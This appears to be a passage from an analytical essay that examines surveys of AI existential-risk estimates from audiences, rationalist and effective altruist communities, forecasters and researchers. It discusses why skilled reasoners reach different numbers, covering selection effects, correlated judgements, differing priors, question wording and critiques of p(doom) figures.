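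More time and a live speaker might have more effect than a short passage. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares, the most worried of Carlsmith's reviewers, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

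About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

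The audience's median before Soares spoke is more striking than the change. It was around 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The assumption that companies would be unimpeded probably raised the answers, and AI had advanced since 2023. But these people had also chosen to attend an event about a book whose title predicts that everyone will die. A recruiter who surveyed only people at such events could easily believe that most thoughtful people are very worried about AI.

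How much attendees already knew did not correlate significantly with their estimates before the talk. This is evidence against the idea that knowing the arguments raises concern, though the result is hard to generalise because even the newcomers were worried enough to come.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
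| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers' estimates changed the most, and their confidence in their answers also rose the most. By the end of the evening, people who knew more about the subject gave lower estimates than people who knew less, the reverse of the pattern in Field's survey. The drop in the experts' estimates comes from only two people, so it may be chance. The rise among newcomers is harder to dismiss and is the best evidence here that hearing the arguments can make people more worried.

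The rise at Harvard is still weak support for the convergence claim. People answered within minutes of hearing one of the authors make his case, and some may have felt pressure to agree, even though the poll was anonymous. Nobody polled them again a month later, and no second audience heard an equally skilled sceptic for an hour. If that talk would have lowered newcomers' estimates by 12 points, the rise at Harvard reflects how easily a good speaker can sway people who are new to a subject.

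## Estimates inside the rationalist and effective altruist communities

Many rationalists and effective altruists have spent years on AI risk, whereas the Harvard audience had chosen to spend an evening on it. If training in reasoning leads people to high estimates, the effect should be easiest to see in these communities. But agreement is also hardest to interpret there, because members read the same essays, practise the same habits of thought and often work for the same few organisations.

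### What the surveys found

The newest figures come from February 2026, just before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports 59 attendees' answers to the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. All of the answers count as high if the threshold is 1%, and at least three-quarters do if it is 10%.

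However, the question doesn't mention AI, and the 25% covers several different fears. One attendee thought most of the danger came from the later effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Attendees also wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power, and leaned slightly against putting more into preventing AI from seizing power by itself.

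LessWrong's users answer a volunteer-run census in most years. In the 2024 edition, the median probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 90% of humanity before 2100 was 30%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 65%. The median was only slightly higher a year earlier, at 35%. The published figure for that year is 65% because the question asked for the chance that humanity would reach 2100 *without* such a catastrophe. The question's heading was "Global Catastrophic Risk", so some people may have given the chance of a catastrophe instead. The median date for the singularity, roughly the point at which AI transforms everything, was 2040 in both years. Another census opened in December 2025, but six months later LessWrong's *Surveys* page listed no results from it.

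Two larger surveys provide less evidence. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) presents selected answers from 5,975 readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, but includes no estimates of AI risk. The Effective Altruism Survey has mainly asked members how highly they would prioritise each cause, so its results bear more on whether skilled reasoners converge on acting on AI risk than on whether they converge on high estimates of it.

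### Two surveys from 2021

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at places such as MIRI, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. The first question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20%. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted, and the median answer was 30%.

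A week after Bensinger published, another team released a survey of 75 people from an overlapping group of organisations. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%. Because the question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, the estimate should have been higher than Bensinger's 30%, but it was a third as large.

Bensinger's survey produced higher estimates partly because of who replied. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were from MIRI, and their median answer to the second question was 70%. In the other survey, only one in 43 was from MIRI. But people from the other organisations named in Bensinger's survey still had a median of 26%, so MIRI can't account for the whole gap. The format may also have mattered. Bensinger asked people to fill in a number, while the other survey offered a list with fourteen options below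 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

Even among specialists who knew the literature, the median estimate could differ by a factor of three within about a year, depending on who answered and how the organisers asked.

### Strong forecasters with community ties

Samotsvety is a small forecasting group that had finished far ahead of its rivals on a platform run by a Georgetown University research centre. In September 2022 its members published a combined forecast of a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first. They gave an 81% chance that transformative AI would arrive by then, which implies a risk of roughly 31% if it does arrive.

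Some of them had earlier discussed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Eli Lifland, a co-founder who also reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, had expected a lot of scepticism, but almost everyone put the chance of AI disempowering humanity by 2070 at 5% or more, and many put it at 10% or more. Good Judgment later recruited superforecasters to assess the same report, and their overall median was 1%.

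Samotsvety is the strongest evidence from these communities that skilled reasoners converge on high estimates, because its members had shown their skill on questions unrelated to AI. But they were already familiar with the subject. Another co-founder, Nuño Sempere, is the former student and counsellor who worked out how to evaluate the European summer camp. Both groups of forecasters had excellent records and read the same report, so skill doesn't explain why Samotsvety was so much more worried. Its members may have understood AI better, or they may have absorbed more of the community's outlook, and we can't tell which from their record on other questions.

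### The results together

| Group and year | Answers | Event | Median | Middle half | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger's first question, 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse for lack of technical safety research | 20% | – | Nothing else here |
| Bensinger's second question, 2021 | 44 | Future drastically worse because AI does not do what its deployers wanted | 30% | – | The other 2021 survey, roughly |
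| Other survey, 2021 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | 10% | – | Bensinger's second question, roughly |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | – | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% (combined forecast) | – | Nothing else here |
| LessWrong census, 2023 | 493 | At least 90% of humanity killed by 2100, any cause | 35% (reversed) | 20% to 70% | LessWrong census, 2024 |
| LessWrong census, 2024 | 236 | The same | 30% | 10% to 65% | LessWrong census, 2023 |
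| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% | 14% to 50% | Nothing else here |

All the medians lie between 10% and 35%, but the events are so different that the seven groups can't be said to agree. The table also doesn't show whether insiders became more worried between 2021 and 2026, because only the census question about all causes was repeated, and its two rounds were a year apart.

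### Well-known members

Prominent people's statements are a poor guide to what the typical member thinks. For example, Alexander had thought from the comments on his blog that his readers wanted very harsh punishments for crime, but 86% of respondents to the Astral Codex Ten survey wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter. Estimates from named people are still useful for showing how far apart experienced members can be.

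Yudkowsky and Soares are at one extreme, nearly certain of disaster if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's. They hope governments will prevent anyone from doing so.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, used to be one of the best-known moderates on AI risk. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. In November 2026 he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. "High" could mean 20% or 60%, so we can't tell how much his overall estimate has changed, but he now expects much of the danger very soon.

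In the comments on the summit survey, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would follow. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, and have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives about 9%, so the same beliefs give a "p(doom)" of 35% or 9%, depending on whether "doom" means takeover or extinction.

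Other insiders who have studied the question closely give much lower numbers. Michael Aird, a researcher who kept a database of published estimates of existential risk, answered Bensinger's first question with about 4% in *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*. He had earlier put the chance that transformative AI would lead to an existential catastrophe at about 10%, a figure he called fairly arbitrary. Bensinger's question was narrower, covering only disasters that more technical research could have prevented. Aird also specified that 4% was his view after taking other people's opinions into account, not his view based on the arguments alone. Few people who state a p(doom) make this distinction, though it matters a lot when counting independent judgements.

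In a 2023 essay, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers who have argued about alignment on LessWrong for years, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%. They reasoned that developers have far more control over an AI than anyone has over a person, because developers can examine every connection in the network and training adjusts all of them directly, while parents and governments have to rely on crude rewards and punishments. They also expected a model trained on human writing to learn ordinary human values before it was capable of sophisticated deception. Critics reply that developers can read every number in a network without understanding what the numbers do together. Still, the essay was a detailed argument from two people who knew the case for concern well.

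One anonymous respondent to Bensinger's survey answered about 2% to both questions, even though they gave a 94% chance that AI would match human abilities. Like the sceptics in FRI's 2023 debate, this person expected very powerful AI but thought disaster unlikely.

### Whether the training improves forecasts

If the communities' teaching makes people better at judging uncertain questions, members who have had more of it should make better forecasts. In 2023 the organiser of the LessWrong census tried to test this by including several questions whose answers he could look up later, such as whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the end of 2024 and whether American share prices would rise. Eighty people answered all of them.

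Their average Brier score was 0.213, a little better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. The 35 people who had read all or nearly all of Yudkowsky's Sequences scored 0.212, although the worst forecaster was among them and the best had read less than a quarter of the Sequences. People who had been members for more than five years did slightly better, scoring 0.202 against about 0.224 for everyone else, but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

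Luck has a large effect on each person's score when there are only about half a dozen questions, so the census could have missed a real benefit. It also can't separate what people learned from what they were like when they arrived. Still, these results give no evidence that long exposure to the community's ideas makes someone's probabilities more trustworthy, including their probability of an AI catastrophe.

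### Who joins and who leaves

Selection can produce a worried community even if everybody in it reasons independently. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments, and 100 of them decide that the risk is at least 10%. Ten of those 100 join the community because they think the problem is urgent. Of the 900 who give lower estimates, only one in 200 joins, which adds four or five people. An outsider who surveyed the community would find that about two-thirds of its members give high estimates, even though only one in ten of the people who studied the arguments do.

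The summit was a strong case of this because its organisers chose whom to invite. A critic commenting on the survey described a loop in which organisers invite people who partly share a set of ideas, give them memos by central figures who hold those ideas, poll them, and then announce that the field's leaders agree. Someone replied on the organisers' behalf that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. This doesn't address the effect of the invitations. Someone who thinks AI risk is negligible is unlikely to lead an organisation that works on it, and would have little reason to attend. Another commenter pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms but don't expect human-level AI soon tend to call themselves AI ethicists and go to other meetings.

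According to a third commenter, the organisers' circle doesn't represent academic machine learning researchers, whose estimates are usually lower, or MIRI and the campaigners who want to pause AI, whose estimates are usually higher. A more representative meeting might have had more low estimates and more high ones.

People also leave the community. A member who concludes that the risk is 0.1% has less reason to keep reading about it, and once they stop visiting LessWrong, they stop answering its surveys. In the 2023 census, "AI content" was a common answer both to what was best about the site and to what was worst. About a quarter of respondents gave 5 or less out of 10 when asked whether it was good for the world that the site had become so heavy in AI alignment. Some of them have probably stopped visiting since, and if they were less worried than those who stayed, the median estimate would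 rise without anyone changing their mind.

### Shared reading, friends and employers

Those who stay have much in common. In the 2024 census, 55% of respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences. More than half identified at least somewhat as effective altruists, and slightly more than half identified at least somewhat as members of the AI alignment community. About one in eight had found a job or an employee through LessWrong, and one in eleven had been in a relationship with someone they met there. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 48% of that year's LessWrong respondents had also taken the Astral Codex Ten survey, so similar results in the two surveys would partly reflect the same people answering twice.

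Social pressure inside these communities can push estimates down as well as up. In the discussion of Bensinger's results, one person recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% in an earlier survey, because they expected respected effective altruists to say 10% and didn't want to make the community look weird. They gave their real number, but other people may have lowered theirs. Pressure in either direction makes answers less independent.

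Forecasts of AI progress also suggest shared sources. When the summit's attendees gave the year by which they thought there was an even chance of AI able to automate more than 90% of jobs, half of their answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Individual forecasters give much wider ranges. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence, a more advanced kind of AI, ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. If the attendees were nearly as uncertain and had worked separately, their central guesses would probably have been more scattered. They may have given similar answers because they had all read the same good evidence or because they had read the same few forecasts.

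### What a hundred correlated opinions are worth

The formula for correlated judges, by which four AI models might be worth little more than one, also shows how much such connections reduce the value of agreement among people. It comes from the variance of an average. Suppose *n* judges make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. If σ² is the variance of one judge's error (roughly, its average squared size), the variance of the group's average is

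σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

For independent judges, *r* is zero and the variance is just σ² / *n*. Dividing σ² by the variance of the group's average gives the effective number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.3, 100 judges are equivalent to 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3, independent judges. Adding more people from the same community barely helps, because the total can't exceed 1/*r*, which is also about 3.3. If the correlation were 0.1, the 100 judges would be equivalent to about nine independent ones.

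Nobody knows how strongly the judges' errors about AI risk are correlated. Researchers could measure this only by comparing many of the judges' estimates with the truth. They can't infer it from how much the judges disagree. If the same book misleads every member of a reading club, for example, their answers all shift in the same direction but may still differ widely for other reasons.

The summit's results show how much depends on this unknown number. Suppose each attendee's answer is the best estimate that the available evidence could support, plus some error. The answers have a standard deviation of about 1.35 in log odds. If the errors were independent, 59 answers would place the best estimate between about 19% and 32%, with 95% confidence. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the range would be about 5% to 66%. This wider range still assumes that the shared error is as likely to lower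 the answers as to raise them, but selection of the kind described above makes it more likely to raise them.

### The reply that the arguments did the selecting

Many members would say that they joined because they had already heard the arguments about AI risk and found them convincing, rather than becoming worried because they joined. Similarly, people choose to study infectious diseases partly because they think epidemics are dangerous, and few people consider that a reason to ignore epidemiologists.

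The reply is partly right, since it rules out attributing members' views to peer pressure alone. But in the example of the 1,000 people, every worried member had also joined because the arguments convinced them. The convergence claim depends on how many equally capable people heard the same arguments and were not convinced, and a survey of members leaves those people out. Epidemiologists also have an advantage over AI forecasters, because they regularly learn from outbreaks where they were wrong.

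Members are bad at guessing each other's estimates, which is some evidence that they think for themselves, since people copying a known consensus would probably guess better. Aird predicted a median of 6% for Bensinger's first question, less than a third of the actual 20%. Bensinger had guessed too high, having once written that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like the one in that question. In his survey, 58% did. But people can take the same assumptions from the same essays without knowing what anyone else concluded.

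Members who first joined for reasons other than AI are more informative than those who joined because of it. About 22% of respondents to the 2024 census had found LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction, and many effective altruists first joined to help the world's poorest people. If these members became worried about AI later, the communities' attraction of people who were already worried can't explain it. But Yudkowsky wrote the fan fiction, so his influence as a shared teacher might still explain the worry among members who came through it.

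The census organiser can sometimes match a person's answers from one year to the next, so he could check whether newcomers' estimates rise as they spend longer in the community. He would also need to find people who left, especially those who left for unrelated reasons, such as a new baby or a move to another city. If these people had known the arguments equally well and their estimates were as high as those of the people who stayed, the departure of dissenters could not be the main reason the remaining members are so worried.

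## Why skilled reasoners reach different numbers

The rationalist and effective altruist communities give some of the highest estimates of AI risk, and their members' judgements are among the least independent. The table compares them with the other cases. (CFAR and the summer camps are missing because they published no probabilities.)

| Case | Who judged | Evidence of skill | Independence | Did estimates converge? |
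|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters, 80 experts | Forecasting records; subject knowledge | Higher for superforecasters than for experts | Hardly: 0.38% and 3% for extinction from AI |
| Debate, 2023 | 11 sceptics, 11 worried participants | Mostly forecasting records; AI knowledge | Low within each side | No: 0.12% and 20% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters | Subject knowledge; forecasting records | Moderate, since panelists can read earlier results | Medians fairly close: 5% and 2.4% for catastrophe by 2100 |
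| AI models, 2026 | Four models from two companies | Strong short-range forecasts | Very low | Loosely: two models gave 1.5% and 7.5% for catastrophe by 2050 |
| Carlsmith's reviewers, 2021–2023 | 12 readers | Knowledge of philosophy, AI or forecasting | Moderate | No: from 0.00002% to over 77% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2,778 authors | Technical knowledge | Fairly high | No: medians of 5% to 10%, widely spread |
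| Samotsvety, 2022 | A small forecasting group | Excellent forecasting record | Low | Unclear: combined forecast of 25% |
| Summit, 2026 | 59 leaders of existential risk work | Experience in the field | Very low | Partly: middle half from 14% to 50% |

Every median or combined forecast above 10% in the table comes from a group with close ties to effective altruism or AI safety. Selection could produce that pattern, but people in these groups also know the arguments best.

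The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so differences in measured skill don't explain much of the disagreement. The rest may come from people's starting assumptions, their trust in long arguments, the questions they answered, or the lack of any tested method for answering them.

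### Starting assumptions

In the 2023 debate, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried participants began from what happened to other animals when a more capable species arrived. These assumptions lead to very different numbers. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Humans have survived for about 3,000 centuries, so the rule puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1 in 3,002, or about 0.03%. Someone who compares AI with the arrival of humans on a continent full of large mammals could easily start above 30%.

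Good reasoning doesn't remove a difference in starting estimates. Suppose two people start at 0.1% and 25%, the medians at the start of the debate, and both see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by ten, which takes the first person to 1% and the second to 77%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 25 percentage points to about 76. To move from 0.1% to 25%, the first person would need evidence 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

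Karger and colleagues suggest that the tournament's participants hardly changed their estimates because they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. That may be so, but even people who update correctly will still disagree widely if their initial estimates were far apart and the evidence is weak.

The two sides may be picturing different things when they think about AI. In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues distinguish between people who evaluate the same object differently and people who represent it differently. They argue that overlooking the second kind of disagreement can make attempts to resolve a conflict fail or even backfire. A sceptic who pictures AI as a tool that businesses slowly adopt may accept every fact a worried colleague mentions and still not see how those facts are relevant to extinction.

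Temperament may affect which view people start with. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the sceptics in its debate spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which suggests they were more conscientious. Some early readers of its report guessed that the worried participants were more open to new experiences. These are only impressions, but if they are right, part of the disagreement existed before the participants read anything about AI.

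If starting assumptions cause most of the disagreement, skilled reasoners don't independently converge on high estimates of AI risk, at least until much stronger evidence arrives. Teaching people how to update their beliefs doesn't give them the same starting assumptions. The sceptics in the debate still assumed slow change after a median of 80 hours, though a defender of the convergence claim could argue that careful reasoners eventually give up that assumption.

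### Trust in long arguments

The case for worry about AI has several steps, and most of them concern systems that don't exist yet. Suppose Cara and Dev both follow an argument that puts catastrophe at 50%. They find no mistake in it, and without it they would each say 0.1%. Cara thinks arguments like this are right 40% of the time, so her estimate is

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 0.1% ≈ 20%

Dev thinks they are right only 1% of the time, which gives about 0.6%. Cara's estimate is more than 30 times his, although both understand the argument equally well.

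Both can cite historical examples. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard worked out that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, nine years before anyone produced one. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued just as neatly that population growth would keep most people close to starvation, but food production then grew faster than he expected.

People who accept all the steps can still disagree about how to combine them. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates argues that ordinary averages mislead when someone's uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and gives a best estimate of about 1.6%. Suppose two models of the future seem equally likely to be right, and one puts the risk at 0.1% and the other at 20%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.4%. The geometric mean may describe a typical model better, but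 the ordinary average is the chance of catastrophe for someone who can't tell which model is right.

This explanation doesn't settle whether skilled reasoners converge on high estimates. If people who trust long arguments made better forecasts on other subjects, Dev would have a reason to move towards Cara's estimate, and we might expect skilled reasoners to become more worried. If they made worse forecasts, Cara should move towards Dev's. Researchers could study this now, using old arguments about technology whose outcomes we know.

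### Different questions and time horizons

Studies disagree partly because they asked about different events. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the debate broadly shared the worried group's views, but thought human extinction was perhaps one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Someone with that view could answer 5% in a survey about extinction and 25% in a survey about extremely bad outcomes without changing their mind.

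Definitions explain much less of the disagreement within a study, where everyone answers the same question. By the end of the debate, the worried participants' median was about 170 times the sceptics', far more than a factor of five. The two sides' estimates were close only when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes.

When skilled reasoners give different numbers because they are answering different questions, they may still hold the same view, so the difference doesn't refute the convergence claim. But reasoners who answer different questions can also give the same number while disagreeing.

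### Percentages and odds

The format in which people give an estimate can affect it even more than the event they are estimating. When the tournament's organisers asked 912 college graduates for percentages, the graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Both were between the superforecasters' median and the experts'.

In the follow-up survey that Grace and colleagues mention, people from the same sample first saw a list of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then gave their estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, 750,000 times lower than before, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, 600,000 times lower.

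The organisers added the examples at the same time as they switched from percentages to odds, though people sometimes attribute the difference to the switch alone. The format probably had some effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find a risk of "1 in 20" more alarming than a risk of 5%. Someone who wants to express "unlikely" may therefore choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. But it is hard to believe that this alone could lower an estimate by a factor of 600,000.

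The examples seem to have affected people's estimates a lot. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that when the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. Karger also recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Her estimate is several times the AI experts' median, but her attitude sounds closer to the superforecasters'.

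The public's answers vary even without the list of examples. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, cited in Rethink Priorities (2024), Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%.

When Karger gave the interview in 2024, his team had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Both groups would probably change their answers less, because many experts already have a number in mind and superforecasters are used to thinking in odds. But if the effect on them were a third as large on a logarithmic scale, their median estimates would still fall by a factor of 100, from 0.38% to about 0.004% for superforecasters and from 3% to 0.03% for AI experts, and neither would count as high.

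The answer format can't fully explain why the two groups disagreed, since both used the same one. It may explain part of the gap if people put different numbers on the same feeling, with one person writing 1% for "very unlikely" and another writing 0.001%. This doesn't refute the convergence claim but makes it harder to test, because whether a group's estimate is "high" may depend on how the questionnaire is written.

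### Numbers without a tested method

In September 2026, Harford quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should therefore keep such numbers out of policy. Their paper *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 and reissued in October 2026, argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for AI.

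One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past cases, as an insurer does with drivers. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the few deaths AI itself has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to today's technology.

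A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how much rarer larger impacts are. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of technical progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as guessing. They cite the wide disagreement among the tournament's participants about the risk of extinction from AI. The middle half of estimates ran from 0.25% to 12% among AI experts and from about zero to 1% among superforecasters.

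Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows them but never gives a probability below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for us to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

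The required numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only about one question in 100 involves an event rare enough to separate them. If researchers asked only about rare events, a few hundred questions could reveal a large exaggeration. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events expects about three to happen. If each event really has a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will, which would be only about 5% likely if the forecaster were right. Karger and his collaborators have started work of this kind, and he suggests asking about deaths from lightning or falling fridges. But a person who judges the risk of lightning well may still judge the risk of AI badly, so the lack of similar past cases remains a problem.

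Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. An uncertain forecaster therefore has reason to answer near the top of their range. To some extent, though, answering high is just correct averaging. A forecaster who can't choose between 0.1% and 20% should answer about 10%, and the rule rewards that answer.

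They accept these forecasts for research or private decisions, but object when a government restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, because of a number that officials can't explain to those affected.

The best reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk. A government that does nothing is acting as if the risk is small or beyond its control, and one that imposes expensive restrictions is acting as if it is large. Karger argues for stating forecasts openly so that people can see where they disagree. He recommends checking whether a decision would be the same at 0.3% and at 3%. If it would, nobody needs to settle which number is right. If not, the decision-maker should be much less confident. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus adds that stating probabilities lets people track who predicts AI progress well.

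This reply is a good argument for writing the numbers down, but it doesn't show that any of them is reliable. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the convergence claim loses most of its value for recruiters, because agreement among skilled people would no longer be evidence that the risk is real. There would also be little reason to expect agreement, except among people who had read the same things. But their critique also applies to low estimates, so it is no reason to be confident that AI is safe. Nor does it refute the attention version of the claim, since a danger that nobody can measure may still deserve careful thought.

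### Whether reasoning skill should produce agreement

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two perfectly rational people have the same starting assumptions, and their estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. The theorem may be one reason people hope that good reasoners will converge, but it doesn't apply to people who start from different assumptions, as the two sides in the AI debate seem to.

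*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes two main standards for judgement. Coherent judgements obey the rules of logic and probability, while correspondent judgements match the truth. A class can teach coherence, but someone who says 0.1% and someone who says 25% can both be coherent. Forecasting tournaments test correspondence, but nobody can yet check that for a catastrophe in 2100. Researchers can at least check whether people give similar answers to similar questions. The graduates whose estimates fell by a factor of 600,000 did badly on that test.

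Skill may even help people defend what they already believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, asked people to interpret a table of results. People who were good with numbers did better when the table was about a skin treatment. But when the same figures were about a ban on carrying guns, answers split along political lines, most widely among those who were best with numbers.

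Later results are mixed. Kahan and Peters repeated the experiment with new participants and found the same pattern. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (2024) reports a motivated numeracy effect on immigration but no extra polarisation among highly numerate people, though its sample was much smaller than planned. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023) reports the result in its title from a large, randomly drawn American sample. In *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that one study reporting a failed replication had too few people, and too little variety in their politics and numeracy, to test his finding. That objection is reasonable for a small study but less convincing for a large random sample.

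Researchers also dispute what the original result means. *Where is the motivation in motivated numeracy* (2024) argues that Kahan's explanation involves motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning. For example, a numerate person may check the figures only when they dislike their first impression, but then calculate honestly.

*Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* reports another failure to replicate the effect. But when participants had to consider competing interpretations before answering, the more numerate ones were more likely to accept a correct answer that contradicted their beliefs. A class could teach that habit, though it may not bring estimates of AI risk closer together. The table in these experiments has a correct reading that anyone can work out, and the sceptics and worried experts in the 2023 debate hardly moved after weeks of considering each other's interpretations.

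These studies don't show that skill generally makes people disagree more, but they give no reason to expect it to produce agreement on a question whose answer can't be checked. AI risk is less partisan than gun control, though Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment within the AI safety community. If so, skilled members may be tempted to defend a high estimate for the same reason that people defend their side on gun control.

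No study appears to have directly tested whether reflective or open-minded people worry more about AI. Good forecasters tend to score well on tests of both traits, so forecasting accuracy is a rough substitute. When the tournament's organisers scored members of the public on short-range questions, the more accurate ones tended to give lower estimates of existential risk. This may be partly because people who give high probabilities to everything score badly on questions about unlikely events. But if a reasoning class made beginners more like the accurate members of that sample, their estimates of AI risk would be more likely to fall than rise.

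## Explaining disagreement as poor reasoning

People on both sides of the AI debate often blame the other side's estimates on poor reasoning. The worried superforecaster in the 2022 tournament wrote of his sceptical colleagues that he "didn't find a way to get them to look closely enough" to understand his view. Others on his side say doubters can't bear to think about extinction, or assume out of habit that the future will resemble the past.

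Doubters have their own explanations for the disagreement. Another superforecaster wrote in an online discussion that "belief that AI risk is high seems fairly central to rationalist identity", and that small groups with a strong sense of superiority rarely examine such beliefs dispassionately. But they granted that rationalists know more about AI risk than superforecasters do, and that the sceptics' preference for the status quo, though useful on most forecasting questions, might mislead them about a revolutionary technology. Other critics say that worried people have mistaken science fiction for forecasting, or that frightening predictions help them raise money.

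Any of these explanations could be true, but thinking of a reason why an opponent might be wrong is much easier than finding out whether they are.

### Explaining an error before showing it

In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis named this habit Bulverism, after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. In a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2023), he argues that we have to establish that someone has made a mistake before we look for its causes. He compares this to checking a sum, where you have to do the arithmetic yourself because speculating about which answer the other person hoped for won't tell you whether they got it right.

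People's motives alone can't show whether they are right, because people often have a motive for believing something true. A company that sells burglar alarms wants its customers to worry about burglars, and burglars do exist.

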